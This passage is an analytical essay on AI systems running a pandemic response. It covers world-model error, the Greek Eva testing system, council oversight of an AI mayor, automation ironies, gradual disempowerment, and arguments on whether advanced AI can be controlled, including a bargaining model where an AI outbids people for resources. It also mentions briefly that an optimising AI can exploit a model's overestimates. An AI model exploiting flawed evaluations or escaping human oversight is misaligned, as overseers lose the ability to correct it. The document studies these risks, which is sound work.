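A policy may do well in a world model because the model is wrong about its effects. Suppose a program compares 100 policies, each of which would really cut admissions by 20 per cent. If the world model's estimates contain independent random errors with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the policy that looks best will appear to cut admissions by about 32.5 per cent on average. This overestimate is due to chance, and it grows as the program compares more policies. An AI that keeps adjusting its policy to get a better score can make the problem worse, because its search favours measures whose benefits the model overestimates.

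Memon and colleagues used their artificial Covid-19 data to check whether the full system's advantage came from errors in the world model. They reran every policy in the simulator that had produced the data, and the ranking of the policies stayed the same. The full system cut admissions by 25.5 per cent in the simulator, compared with 22.0 per cent in the world model, so its advantage did not depend on those errors. However, the simulator is itself a simplified model of an epidemic. No such check is possible for the real data, so the figure of 59.3 per cent rests on the world model alone.

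The world model predicted too many admissions for the Omicron wave, and the lessons from that wave compensated by scaling the model's estimates down. Memon and colleagues then used the same lessons with another world model, which predicted too few admissions in an artificial first wave. Admissions rose by 12.1 per cent overall and by 29.5 per cent in Nevada. They recommend building a separate set of lessons for each setting, but at the start of a new pandemic there would be no earlier waves of that disease to learn from.

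Memon and colleagues trained five versions of the world model from different random starting points. The versions' predictions differed most where the forecasts later proved least accurate, so a health ministry could use these differences to decide which forecasts to distrust. But it should not assume that the 95 per cent prediction ranges are accurate, because they contained only about 68 per cent of outcomes.

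### Disturbances and people outside the simulation

A simulation's designers can only include disturbances they have thought of. Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan varied transmission at random each day, but their simulated mayor received perfect case counts and every restriction took effect at once. If the reports were nine days late, as in Casella's model of Italy, the mayor would see figures about 40 per cent too low while the epidemic was growing unchecked. Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan also list constraints that their city lacks, including courts, elections, lobbying and slow bureaucracies. A real mayor may have to wait for a council vote before closing restaurants and then defend the decision in court.

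The residents in these simulations also don't react as real people would. The cautious residents follow one fixed formula, so they don't tire of restrictions, hide symptoms to avoid isolation or lose trust in a mayor who reverses a decision. EpiWorld's world model was trained on data that include people's reactions, but only to measures that governments have used. If the AI proposes a new combination of measures, the model has to extrapolate how people will respond.

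Some researchers use language models to play the people as well. In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026), teams of AI agents playing the beer game reproduced the growing swings in orders that human teams produce, but their orders varied much less than people's. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) tests language models as substitutes for human managers, and its title suggests the same weakness. A simulated city populated this way might respond correctly on average but contain too few people who ignore every rule or who stay home at the first reported case. This matters in an epidemic because a small group that keeps meeting can sustain an outbreak after everyone else has become careful.

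Another reason for caution is the age of the models. GPT-5 nano was small even when OpenAI released it in 2025, and the models that Shi and colleagues compared include GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1 mini. Models available in late 2026 are much more capable and might act earlier without being given a paragraph about feedback loops. But newer models have not always done better on these tasks. GPT-5 did worse than much older models in EpiWorld, and Claude Opus 5.5 over-ordered more than any other model in the typhoon test. Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan have published their code, so anyone could repeat the experiment with a current model and add the constant restriction level as a benchmark.

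### Border testing in Greece

In the summer of 2020, Greece let an AI system called Eva make a much narrower decision about a real epidemic. The country had reopened to tourists but could test only some of them, and Eva chose which ones at 40 points of entry. Before they arrived, travellers filled in a form with details such as their age, sex and place of origin. Eva used recent test results to estimate how common infection was in each group of travellers. It directed tests to the groups with the highest estimates, but kept some for groups with little data, in case infections were rising there unnoticed.

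In a 2021 *Nature* paper, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues estimated that Eva found 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing would have, and 1.25 to 1.45 times as many as a policy based on the official case and death figures of the travellers' home countries. Greece did not run these alternatives alongside Eva, so the researchers estimated their results from Eva's own data.

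Eva had several advantages that an AI mayor would lack. It chose among thousands of travellers every day, laboratories returned the results within about two days, and its goal was to find more infected people with the same number of tests. A mistaken choice wasted some tests and let some infected travellers through, but the next day's tests could correct the estimates. A mayor who decides weekly makes about 50 decisions a year, and their effects overlap.

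## Whether people can keep control of the AI that runs the response

An AI mayor can't find all its own mistakes by trial and error, so the people overseeing it have to catch the rest. Their oversight is a feedback loop with the same parts as the one that controls the epidemic. They measure the AI's decisions and results, and their levers are the orders they can give it. The delay is the time between a bad decision by the AI and the effect of their correction.

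### An overseer with three responses

Suppose the AI sends the city council a plan each week, and the council can approve it, reject it or pause the AI. Choosing among these three responses conveys about 1.6 bits. If a plan has three possible settings for each of the city's 20 districts, there are about 3.5 billion possible plans, and specifying one takes 31.7 bits. The council therefore can't put its own plan into effect with a single decision.

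The council could do so over many rulings if the AI asked about one district at a time. The council would choose one of the three settings for each district, and its 20 answers would pick out one of the 3.5 billion plans. But if the AI submits only finished plans, it decides which ones to offer, and the council could reject ten in a row without seeing the one it wanted.

Preventing harm takes much less information. People can stop millions of bad plans just by rejecting them, provided that whatever happens after a rejection is safe. Doing nothing in an epidemic is often unsafe. In the simulated city, infections grow by 53 per cent in a week if a rejection leaves the city fully open. If the law instead imposes a restriction level of 0.7 after every rejection, R falls to 0.88 and infections shrink, however bad the rejected plan was.

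The council also has ways to control the AI that the figure of 1.6 bits leaves out. It can set rules in advance. A rule that no more than five districts may close at once excludes about 70 per cent of the 3.5 billion plans every week, without a new ruling. The council can also change the goal. Lowering the ceiling on new infections from 600 a day to 300 will change every later plan. But rules and goals cover only the problems that somebody has thought of, so the council still needs the weekly veto for the rest.

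The council's rulings carry little information if it seldom uses its veto. If it approves 95 per cent of plans, rejects 4 per cent and pauses the AI for 1 per cent, each ruling has an entropy of only 0.3 bits. If it approves everything, the entropy is zero, and the city would be run the same way without a council.

### Checking before and checking afterwards

The council can check a plan before it takes effect or judge it afterwards by its results. Suppose it judges by results and the AI wrongly reopens the city. The case reports are nine days old, the council meets once a month, and its new instructions take about four days to reach the AI's next decision. The average delay before the mistake is corrected is about 28 days, and infections can grow more than fivefold in that time.

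Checking first avoids this but slows control of the epidemic. If each approval takes three days, the city loses the three days it gained by letting an AI decide at once, and an unrestrained epidemic grows by a fifth in that time. The council could let the AI tighten restrictions immediately but require approval to loosen them, because an infection, unlike a restaurant closure, can't be undone. This would protect health but harm businesses, so it suits a council that worries more about infections than closures.

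Overseers can also let a program choose which decisions they review. In the tests of EpiWorld, the system referred only about 50 decisions to a person, few enough to examine each one properly. But the person never sees a bad decision that satisfies the rules.

### Four requirements for being in control

Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They list four requirements for control, each of which can fail when people oversee a pandemic response.

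| Requirement | How it can fail | Pandemic case |
|---|---|---|
| Setting and resetting goals | People can't agree on a goal, choose one out of reach, or can't change it | An outbreak stops parliament from meeting, so nobody can change the AI's infection ceiling |
| A working control loop | Sensing, deciding or acting breaks down | The council judges the AI by reported cases after laboratories have cut back on testing |
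| Requisite variety | The overseers have too few responses, or don't use those they have | The law lets the council impose its own plan, but nobody on its staff can draw one up |
| Aligned goals | Parts of the system work against the whole or against one another | One ministry pays people to eat in restaurants while another tries to reduce contact |

The restaurant case happened in Britain in August 2020. The Treasury paid half the cost of meals, up to £10 a person, while health officials were still asking people to keep their distance. Both departments were pursuing goals the government had approved.

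A government's goals can also become hard to change because of the AI it has bought. Chin and colleagues describe an organisation that buys an expensive AI and then can't afford to replace it when the organisation's goals change. A city might buy a system built to minimise infections, then want it to protect hospitals and keep schools open once a vaccine arrives. If the supplier is the only one who can make that change, the city has lost part of its ability to set goals, even though the AI still does what it was built to do.

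The requirements can conflict. Chin and colleagues point out that rules which keep a subordinate aligned usually reduce what it can do. For example, if the council lets the AI change the restriction level by at most 0.1 a week, the AI can't surprise the city with a sudden lockdown, but it needs seven weeks to go from no restrictions to the 0.625 that halts growth.

### Losing control without an AI gaining it

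All of these failures can happen without an AI that seeks power. Chin and colleagues argue that people can lose control because AI reduces their capacity or adds more disturbances than they can handle. In 2024 the payments company Klarna reported that its AI assistant had held 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month and resolved queries in under two minutes, compared with eleven minutes for people. The company cut back on hiring. Service then deteriorated, especially in unusual cases, and Klarna started hiring again. A health ministry that dismissed its contact tracers because AI was faster would be worse off than Klarna, because infections could double several times before it had trained new tracers.

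AI can also overwhelm the people who are supposed to hear objections. Chin and colleagues cite courts that must sort through AI-generated evidence and journals that receive large numbers of AI-written papers. Suppose the council can hear 50 appeals against closures each week, and AI tools raise the number filed from 40 to 5,000. Residents would still have the right to appeal, but hardly any would get a hearing.

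Relying on a few suppliers creates another risk. According to Chin and colleagues, three companies accounted for 88 per cent of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces in 2025. If many health ministries relied on the same model, one misjudgement by it could affect them all at once. Human advisers in different countries would be less likely to make the same mistake simultaneously.

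The weakness of this account is that it counts almost any failure to achieve a goal as some loss of control, so it is easy to find cases that AI has contributed to. Chin and colleagues accept that many such losses are temporary and that control at a higher level can survive them, as it did at Klarna. Their framework helps a city find which part of its oversight has failed, but gives no estimate of how likely a lasting loss is.

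### The ironies of automation

People who rely on an automated system may lose the skills they need to oversee it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper on industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a task because they think people are unreliable, then expect people to supervise the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over demands more skill than routine operation, because something has already gone wrong, but operators who rarely do the work get worse at it. They also struggle to concentrate for more than about half an hour on a process where little happens. If engineers chose a computer because it decides better or faster than people, operators can't easily check its decisions as it makes them.

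Bainbridge also warned that automatic control can hide a growing fault by compensating for it. Suppose an AI holds infections steady in the simulated city while new variants raise R₀. It needs a restriction level of 0.625 when R₀ is 2, 0.83 at 3, 0.94 at 4 and a complete lockdown at 5. Daily cases stay flat until R₀ passes 5, then rise rapidly because the AI can't tighten restrictions any further. A council that watched only the case numbers would get no warning, but the rising restriction level would have shown the trouble months earlier.

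Recent studies suggest that people can lose skills quickly. Chin and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Budzyń and others of doctors who used AI to find growths in the bowel. Working without AI, these doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28 per cent of examinations before their clinics introduced it and in 22 per cent afterwards. The study compared two periods instead of assigning doctors at random, so other changes may explain part of the fall.

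Randomised trials avoid that problem. In three trials from 2026 by Liu and others (a different group from the network researchers), participants solved problems with an AI assistant that the researchers then withdrew without warning. Chin and colleagues report that in the fractions test, these participants solved 57 per cent of the problems, compared with 73 per cent for people who had never had the assistant. They also gave up more often, so some of the difference may be due to lower persistence rather than lost skill. Either would be a problem for a city whose AI fails in the middle of an epidemic.

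The effect depends on how people work with the AI. Randazzo and others (2025) studied management consultants and found that those who questioned and extended the AI's answers learned new skills, as did those who gave it only selected tasks and made the judgements themselves. Consultants who let the AI do both the analysis and the evaluation learned no new skills. A council that asks an AI for a finished plan and approves it resembles the last group.

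Adding more reviewers doesn't necessarily help. In May 2026 Starbucks Korea launched a "Tank Day" promotion on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, with a slogan that an AI tool had reportedly helped to write. Many people thought the promotion mocked the country's democracy movement, and the company dismissed its chief executive. Chin and colleagues report that seven people took part in a four-stage approval process and that some signed without opening the attachments. Staff reportedly added the slogan later without submitting it for approval. If each reviewer relies on the others to look, seven may catch no more errors than one, whereas seven independent reviewers who each miss half of all errors would together miss fewer than one in a hundred.

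Bainbridge suggested that operators run the process by hand for a short time in every shift or, failing that, practise on a simulator. City officials could practise in a similar way by writing their own plan every ten weeks before seeing the AI's. This would give them about five practice runs a year, and the council could look more closely wherever the two plans differed.

### Gradual disempowerment

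Officials in a single agency may lose their skills. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose influence over whole societies in a similar way, through many small, reasonable decisions to let AI do more.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments broadly serve people for two reasons. People steer them openly by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and both depend on people's work and cooperation. Wages make up about 60 per cent of the American economy, and consumer spending about 70 per cent. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. If AI does the work, that dependence weakens. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue, which need less from their citizens and often respond less to them.

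The lockdowns of 2020 relied on this kind of cooperation. No police force could have watched every home, so governments had to persuade most people to comply, and they risked open defiance if they asked for too much. An AI that tracked phones and issued fines could enforce a lockdown with much less consent. Residents could still vote, but they would lose the power to make a bad rule fail by ignoring it.

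Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive the process, because companies and countries that insist on close human oversight will fall behind those that don't. Losses of human control in one area also spread to others. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on influencing laws and public opinion, which makes it harder for governments to protect workers. Oversight boards might continue to meet but have little control over the AI systems that carry out policy. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) adds that an institution loses some of its ability to exercise human judgement each time it bypasses that judgement, which extends Bainbridge's point about operators to whole institutions.

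Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios contain only amplifying feedback. In them, society slides towards disaster without serious opposition, although people have often organised against technologies they disliked. Jedlička expects protest, political conflict and changes of opinion to slow, divert or reverse the process. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance but argue that the same pressures would weaken it. Neither paper measures whether the damping or the amplifying feedback is stronger.

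Resistance also depends on people noticing what is happening. Residents of the cautious city stay at home because they can see cases rising. In the milder scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people would see economic growth, less crime and better public services, but they would have no daily count showing that their influence was declining.

Other critics question whether handing over decisions is a loss. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) holds that deferring to an AI is not harmful in itself, but can be if it leaves people with a distorted picture of reality or value judgements that aren't really theirs. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way to get it back. By that standard, a city could let an AI run its epidemic response for ten years without being permanently disempowered,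 if it could still end the arrangement. To do that, the city would need its own access to the data, staff who could take over, and the legal right to switch systems.

Laws could guarantee all of these, but someone has to enforce the laws. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models people and an AI as parties to a bargain. Institutions that protect people last only while the share of resources people need is smaller than what the AI would lose by doing without them plus what it would lose in a conflict. Suppose people need 5 per cent of resources. If the AI would lose 4 per cent by doing without them and 3 per cent in a conflict, it does better to respect the institutions. If it no longer needs people at all, the 3 per cent it would lose in a conflict is too little to protect them. Even in a vastly larger economy, the paper argues, people would still need land,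 food and energy, and an AI could outbid them for these. The model assumes that the AI wants those resources for itself. Kulveit and colleagues don't need that assumption, because in their account the pressure comes from competition among companies and governments.

### From "no perfect control" to "no adequate control"

Some researchers argue that lasting control of advanced AI is impossible. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) asks how humanity can benefit from a superior intelligence while remaining safely in control. The paper focuses on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and concludes that people can make AI safer but never completely safe.

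Yampolskiy distinguishes four kinds of control by imagining a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control it stops at the first safe place. Under aligned control it works out that the passenger probably wants a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control it doesn't wait for orders, and might drive to a gym because it calculates that the passenger needs exercise. As the car gets better at protecting the passenger from bad orders, the passenger decides less. Yampolskiy concludes that people can't be fully safe and fully in control at the same time.

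Another part is a logical puzzle. If someone orders an AI to disobey, it can't obey the order without disobeying it. This proves that no AI can obey every order, but the proof depends on an order that no council needs to give. An AI that followed every order about restrictions and failed only at this one would be controllable enough for a city.

Results from computer science have the same limitation. No program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever do some specified thing. But engineers only have to check the program they plan to use, and Yampolskiy agrees that they can fully verify a simple one that plays noughts and crosses. This reply is weaker for today's large AI models, which nobody can verify in that way. Still, the impossibility proof alone doesn't show that any particular system can't be verified.

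The crucial step in Yampolskiy's argument is from "not completely safe" to "not safe enough", which he justifies by arguing that partial safety means nothing when the survival of humanity is at stake. If the risk of catastrophe is 1 per cent every year, the chance of avoiding one for a century is only 37 per cent, and over a long enough period it approaches zero. But this conclusion depends on the risk never falling. If the risk starts at 1 per cent a year and halves every ten years, the total never exceeds about 14 per cent, however long people wait, just as the size of an outbreak is limited when R is below one. A total risk of 14 per cent is much better than near certainty, though it may well be unacceptable, which is a judgement about how much risk to take.

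Chin and colleagues accept the premise but reject the conclusion. They argue that nobody has absolute control over anything, because goals can always turn out to be unattainable and no system can counter every disturbance. A shepherd with a dog can still move a flock without directing each sheep. The comparison works for an AI that sets restrictions in a city, where people can correct most mistakes later. It works less well for Yampolskiy's superintelligence, because sheep can't outwit a shepherd, and a single failure to control a superintelligence might leave nobody to correct it.

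Yampolskiy also quotes an earlier objection by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that calling safe AI impossible is a claim about every possible design, so a single working design would refute it. Yudkowsky thought people might well fail to build one in time, but he wanted them to study the problem in detail before declaring it unsolvable. Yampolskiy answers that nobody has shown it to be solvable either. That is a good reason not to assume that a solution exists, but it doesn't prove that safe AI is impossible.

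Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of the research programme AI Safety Camp, and the philosopher Forrest Landry reach a similar conclusion by a different route. Ellen set out the argument in a 2023 essay, *The Control Problem: Unsolved or Unsolvable?* It concerns AI that maintains and reproduces its own machinery without human help, and has four steps:

1. The machinery's parts keep changing, and those changes affect the world around it.
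2. Changes that help the machinery to survive and spread become more common, as in evolution, whether or not anyone intended them.
3. Machines need different conditions from living things, so these changes gradually make the world unfit for people.
4. Any built-in controller can detect and correct only some of the effects, so harmful ones accumulate.

The second step needs errors or variations that persist. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI systems could preserve their goals for extremely long periods by storing several copies and correcting any that differ. If each of three copies independently has a one-in-a-million chance of an error in a year, the chance that two or more have errors that year is about three in a trillion. Correcting copies this way protects the AI's stored instructions, but not the air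 and water around its factories, which are Ellen and Landry's main concern.

The fourth step resembles the claim that a controller must be as complex as what it controls. Both are weak because one response can often handle many disturbances. To complete the argument, Ellen and Landry would have to show that harmful effects multiply faster than any controller could correct them, but they have no measurements of either rate. The argument also doesn't apply to an AI mayor that depends on the city's electricity, laboratories and staff. It would start to apply if AI systems ran their own mines, power stations and chip factories.

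### The November 2026 dispute over handing decisions to AI

AI companies' leaders have begun to argue in public about how much authority people should hand over to AI. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for the news site Axios that some employees of the AI company Anthropic expect humanity to hand authority to superintelligent systems, and think that in many cases it should. Mills also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in favour of letting AI decide when lives depend on the decision. Amodei had also said that people would want to stay in charge of many things even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, spoke against a handover without naming Anthropic.

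*Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), a Newsweek article, reports that Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and that an Axios report had confused AI governing society with AI completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a drug. Axios stood by its report. Castro suggests that the AI company leaders may disagree less than they appear to, since Altman's stated position resembles Amodei's and all their companies are automating more and more work.

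Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, has described a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will replace people as the main force in society. In a lecture covered by The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball said his peers hold this view because they think the change is inevitable, not because they think it is good, and he urged the audience to reject it.

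Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is hard to apply to a pandemic. If the council sets a ceiling of 300 infections a day and a limit on how long schools may close, an AI that chooses the weekly restrictions is completing a task. The AI mayor that Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan tested had no such ceiling, so it also decided how many infections to accept, which voters normally expect an elected government to decide.

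## Central control, local control and the case against aiming for control

An AI that respects a ceiling set by an elected council would still be a single controller making decisions for a whole city. The alternative is to divide those decisions among many people or systems, each responsible for a small part. Economists argued about this choice for much of the twentieth century, though they were writing about producing goods rather than controlling a disease.

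### Knowledge that only local people have

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that a central planner's main problem is obtaining the facts, since working out the best plan from complete facts would be a matter of logic. Experts can collect scientific knowledge, but much useful knowledge concerns a particular time and place, such as which machine is idle or which ship is about to sail half empty. Statistics lose this knowledge because compiling them means lumping together items that differ in location and quality. Hayek concluded that a planner must leave decisions that depend on such knowledge to the "man on the spot".

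That person also needs to know how a decision fits with everyone else's, and Hayek thought that prices provide most of this information. Suppose a tin mine closes. The price of tin rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it or switch to substitutes, although hardly any of them know about the mine. They would do the same if the price rose because someone found a new use for tin.

Local knowledge matters in epidemics too. A care home manager may know that two of the nurses also work at another home across town, which no case report would show. But an epidemic has no signal that works as well as a price. The number of reported cases comes closest, since residents who see it rise become more careful without knowing why it rose. In the simulated city, 2,000 people a day still catch the disease despite this caution. People mostly weigh their own risk, and someone who goes to a party while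 infected doesn't suffer the illnesses that follow. Hayek's argument supports leaving the care home's rota to its manager, but it gives no reason to expect that thousands of separate decisions will bring R below one.

### Whether a computer could do the market's work

The Polish economist Oskar Lange proposed in the 1930s that a socialist government could find the right prices by trial and error, raising a price when demand exceeded supply and lowering it when supply exceeded demand. In a 1967 essay, *The Computer and the Market*, he wrote that the answer had become much simpler because a computer could solve the equations in less than a second.

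Lange described the market as a feedback device from before the age of electronics. It is slow, and prices might never settle. Its corrections can also overshoot, as when farmers respond to a high price by planting so much that the next year's price collapses. Lange still saw uses for the market, because some economic processes involve too many goods for any computer to handle, and planners would need actual sales to confirm their forecasts of what consumers would buy.

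This was a reply to economists who had said nobody could solve so many equations. It does not answer Hayek's 1945 argument, because someone would still have to tell the computer what every factory can make and what every household wants.

The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, questioned even the claim about speed. Shalizi considered linear programming, which finds the best plan when costs and outputs grow in proportion to the quantities produced. With n quantities to choose and m constraints, such as the number of machines available, the best guaranteed methods need a number of steps proportional to

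(m + n)^(3/2) × n² × log(1/ε),

where ε is the error that the planner will accept. If n and m both grow a thousandfold, the time grows by a factor of 1,000^3.5, or about 30 billion.

The Soviet Union had about 12 million distinct products in 1983. Shalizi assumed, generously for 2012, that a desktop computer could plan the quantities of all of them in one second. But a coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so the plan has to count the same product in different places separately. With a thousand places there are 12 billion quantities, and the calculation takes about a thousand years. As far as anyone knew, calculating only the best prices would take as long.

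That figure depends heavily on its assumptions. Today's largest data centres are far more than a thousand times as fast as a desktop computer from 2012, although it is hard to split this kind of calculation among many chips. Better methods would also help. If the running time grew only in proportion to the number of quantities, the same plan would take 17 minutes.

Controlling an epidemic in a city is a much smaller problem. Setting a restriction level for each of 20 districts every week for a year involves choosing 1,040 quantities. Separate weekly instructions for a million residents would involve 52 million, which would take about three minutes to compute on Shalizi's assumptions if the formula applied. It doesn't apply to epidemics, because new infections depend on the number of susceptible people multiplied by the number of infectious people. No general method is sure to find the best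 plan for this kind of problem in a reasonable time, so a controller has to settle for a good one.

Shalizi argues that people's goals conflict, a problem that faster computers would not solve. To compare two plans, a planner has to know how many towels are worth one nappy, and people disagree about such trade-offs. Voters could choose between summaries of the plans, but the planning staff would then fill in the details, which also favour some people over others. A city council might vote to keep schools open above all else and leave an AI to decide whether gyms or churches should close instead.

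People may also dislike a plan once they see its results, even if they voted for it, so planners need a way to find out. Shalizi says markets provide this feedback, since producers soon learn what sells. But a market gives the wishes of rich people more weight than those of poor people.

A planner could speed up the calculation by dividing it into parts and ignoring most of the connections between them. Shalizi points out that the parts would then look much like firms in a market. Real economies already mix planning and markets, because firms plan internally and trade with one another. In a follow-up, *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* (2012), Shalizi adds that planning is entirely possible with good data, a clear objective and a small enough problem, and that more computing power allows larger problems to be solved.

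*A Formalization of Austrian Economics. Praxeological Foundations* (2026) presents a theorem that no algorithm can determine, for every possible economy and policy objective, whether some allocation of resources achieves the objective. Faster computers could not remove this limit. Like the proof that no program can check every other program, the theorem leaves open whether a planner could answer the question for one particular economy.

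### Moving the knowledge to the centre

AI might weaken Hayek's argument as well as Shalizi's. In slides for a September 2025 workshop, Hitzig and Brynjolfsson say the main principle of organisational design is to put knowledge and decisions in the same place. Hayek wanted to move the decisions to the people with the knowledge. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI makes it easier to move the knowledge to headquarters instead. AI can turn know-how that existed only in people's heads into data a company can own, and can process much more information than managers could.

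Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers, and find early evidence largely consistent with this. They also discuss conditions that would still favour local decisions. They worry mainly that economic centralisation could lead to political centralisation and that people would have less reason to invest in their own skills.

In the care home example, an AI that could read the rotas of every home in the city might detect the two nurses before either manager did. But the AI would depend on the homes recording shifts honestly, and a manager who expected it to send staff home might leave some shifts out. Shalizi knows of no good mathematical remedy for people who lie to planners.

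It is hard to test fairly whether a central computer would do better. In *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, Fernández Salguero (2026) ran a computational planner and two versions of a market through the same artificial economies, each with 150 sectors and 140 firms. Each was scored on a combination of unmet needs, inequality, corruption and other harms, with lower scores being better. The planner averaged 0.10 and the better of the two markets averaged 0.27.

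Fernández Salguero then explains why these scores do not show that planning is better. The planner used the table of which industries supply which, but the firms did not. In a typical run, about 41 per cent of sectors had no firm, and none could enter later. The program also fixed the planner's violations of people's rights at zero. Anyone comparing an AI mayor with local decision-makers would have to avoid the same faults, for example by giving both the same case reports.

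Fernández Salguero considers the choice between a single planner and a pure market too crude, and suggests testing what the political scientist Elinor Ostrom called polycentric governance. In this arrangement, many partly independent centres have overlapping authority. Local bodies keep their own knowledge and freedom to adapt, while higher ones set standards and settle conflicts.

### Beer's viable system model

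Stafford Beer, a British management consultant, had designed an arrangement of this kind by the early 1970s. According to *Cybernetics in the Anthropocene* (Pickering, 2025), Beer defined cybernetics as the science of exceedingly complex systems, meaning systems nobody can fully grasp. His viable system model describes five functions that an organisation needs to survive in a changing environment. The right-hand column applies them to a pandemic.

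| Function | What it does | In a pandemic response |
|---|---|---|
| System 1: operations | Does the organisation's work | District teams test people and trace contacts |
| System 2: coordination | Stops the operating units from disrupting one another | A shared booking system keeps districts from sending all their samples to one laboratory |
| System 3: management of the present | Divides resources among the units and checks their work | A city office moves staff to the worst-hit districts |
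| System 4: outlook | Watches the outside world and prepares for the future | Scientists look for new variants |
| System 5: policy | Settles the purpose and balances present needs against future ones | The elected council sets the ceiling on infections |

The model is nested. Each district team needs all five functions on a smaller scale, and the city's whole response is one operating unit in the national response. Units regulate themselves as far as they can. If a unit can't solve a problem within an agreed time, a warning goes up to the next level. Beer called these warnings algedonic signals, from the Greek words for pain and pleasure.

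Beer chose this design because of Ashby's law. Suppose each of the 20 districts can be in one of ten situations in a given week. Together they have 10²⁰ possible combinations, or 66 bits of variety, far more than a city office could answer one by one. If each district handles its own problems 95 per cent of the time, the office hears from one district a week on average. It then has to deal with one of 200 possible cases, or 7.6 bits. Gershenson notes that a controller facing an environment with too little variety may need to add some, as a health department does when it tries several ways of tracing contacts.

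Escalation can miss a problem that is small everywhere. Suppose a city has 20 districts, each of which normally sees five cases of unusual pneumonia a week and reports upwards only when it sees more than ten. If a new disease raises the number to eight in every district, no district sends a warning, and any one of them could easily see eight cases by chance. But the city's total has risen from 100 to 160, which would almost never happen by chance. The centre therefore has to watch the totals as well as wait for warnings. Each level that tries to solve a problem before passing it on also adds to the loop delay.

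### Chile's Cybersyn

In 1971 Salvador Allende's socialist government in Chile was taking over large parts of industry, and it invited Beer to help manage them. The project, called Cybersyn, had four parts:

- a network of telex machines, which sent typed messages between factories and the capital, Santiago
- a computer program that compared each factory's figures, such as output and absences, with their usual range
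- a simulation of the Chilean economy
- an operations room with seven chairs, where officials could discuss the figures displayed on the walls

When a figure left its usual range, the program was meant to alert the factory first. Officials higher up would hear about it only if the factory had not solved the problem in time.

In October 1972 truck owners who opposed Allende went on strike, and many shopkeepers and professionals joined them. The government set up a command centre and used the telex network to find out where goods were short, which roads were open and which trucks it could still send. The historian Eden Medina writes in *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011) that the network carried about 2,000 messages a day. According to popular accounts, the government supplied Santiago with about 200 trucks while 40,000 drivers were on strike. The strike ended in early November, after Allende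 brought military commanders into the cabinet.

The episode suggests that fast, detailed messages help a government respond when its usual arrangements break down. We can learn much less from it about computer control of an economy, because people read the messages and decided what to do, and the operations room was not yet finished. Nobody knows how the government would have managed with telephones alone, or how long the strike would have lasted without the change of cabinet.

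Critics also read too much into Cybersyn. The political economist Milton Mueller, in *Control*, describes it as an attempt to run Chile's economy from a central computing hub. He quotes Medina's judgement that real-time data on most of the economy "remained a pipe dream", and adds that Hayek could have said so 30 years earlier. Fernández Salguero also draws on Medina, but emphasises collecting data locally, referring only some problems upwards and leaving decisions to people. This account is closer to Beer's model. The project did fail to collect the data it needed, but Chile had so few computers, and its economy was in such crisis, that it would have struggled to do so under any design. A military coup ended the work in September 1973, less than two years after Beer first arrived.

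Beer also proposed Cyberfolk, a dial in every home on which citizens could show how satisfied they were with the government. Mueller objects that nobody had worked out how the readings would lead to laws or bind officials. Residents could use the same kind of dial to judge an AI mayor, but the dial alone would give them no way to change the mayor's decisions.

### Enough variety at each scale

Beer's model does not specify which decisions belong at which level. The physicist Yaneer Bar-Yam extended Ashby's law to address this. He argued that a controller needs enough different responses at every scale on which disturbances occur. Norman and Bar-Yam (2016), in *Special Operations Forces*, apply the idea to armies and living bodies. Muscles work together to move a limb, which lets a person catch a baseball, something the immune system can't do. But muscles can't remove a bacterium without destroying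 healthy tissue. The cells of the immune system handle such tiny invaders by acting separately.

Having more of one kind of response means having less of the other. Suppose 20 teams can each do one of two things. If they choose independently, they have 2²⁰ (about a million) combined responses, but their efforts largely cancel out at the scale of the whole country. If they must all do the same thing, the effect is large, but they have only two responses.

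In a pandemic, every point of entry needs to apply the same border rule. Suppose a country has ten airports, each receiving ten infected travellers a day, and people can travel freely within the country. If nine airports quarantine every arrival and the tenth does not, ten infected people still join the population each day, instead of 100. If cases inside the country double every 11.4 days, as in the simulated city, this tenfold reduction delays the epidemic by only 38 days. A national authority can prevent this by imposing the rule at every airport.

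Contact tracing needs variety instead. With 300 new cases a day and ten contacts for each, somebody has to make 3,000 decisions a day about whom to test or isolate. The right decision may depend on whether two people rode in the same car or only used the same car park, which a local tracer can ask about. A single national rule to isolate everyone who had been in the same building would confine many people who were never at risk and miss those who met outdoors.

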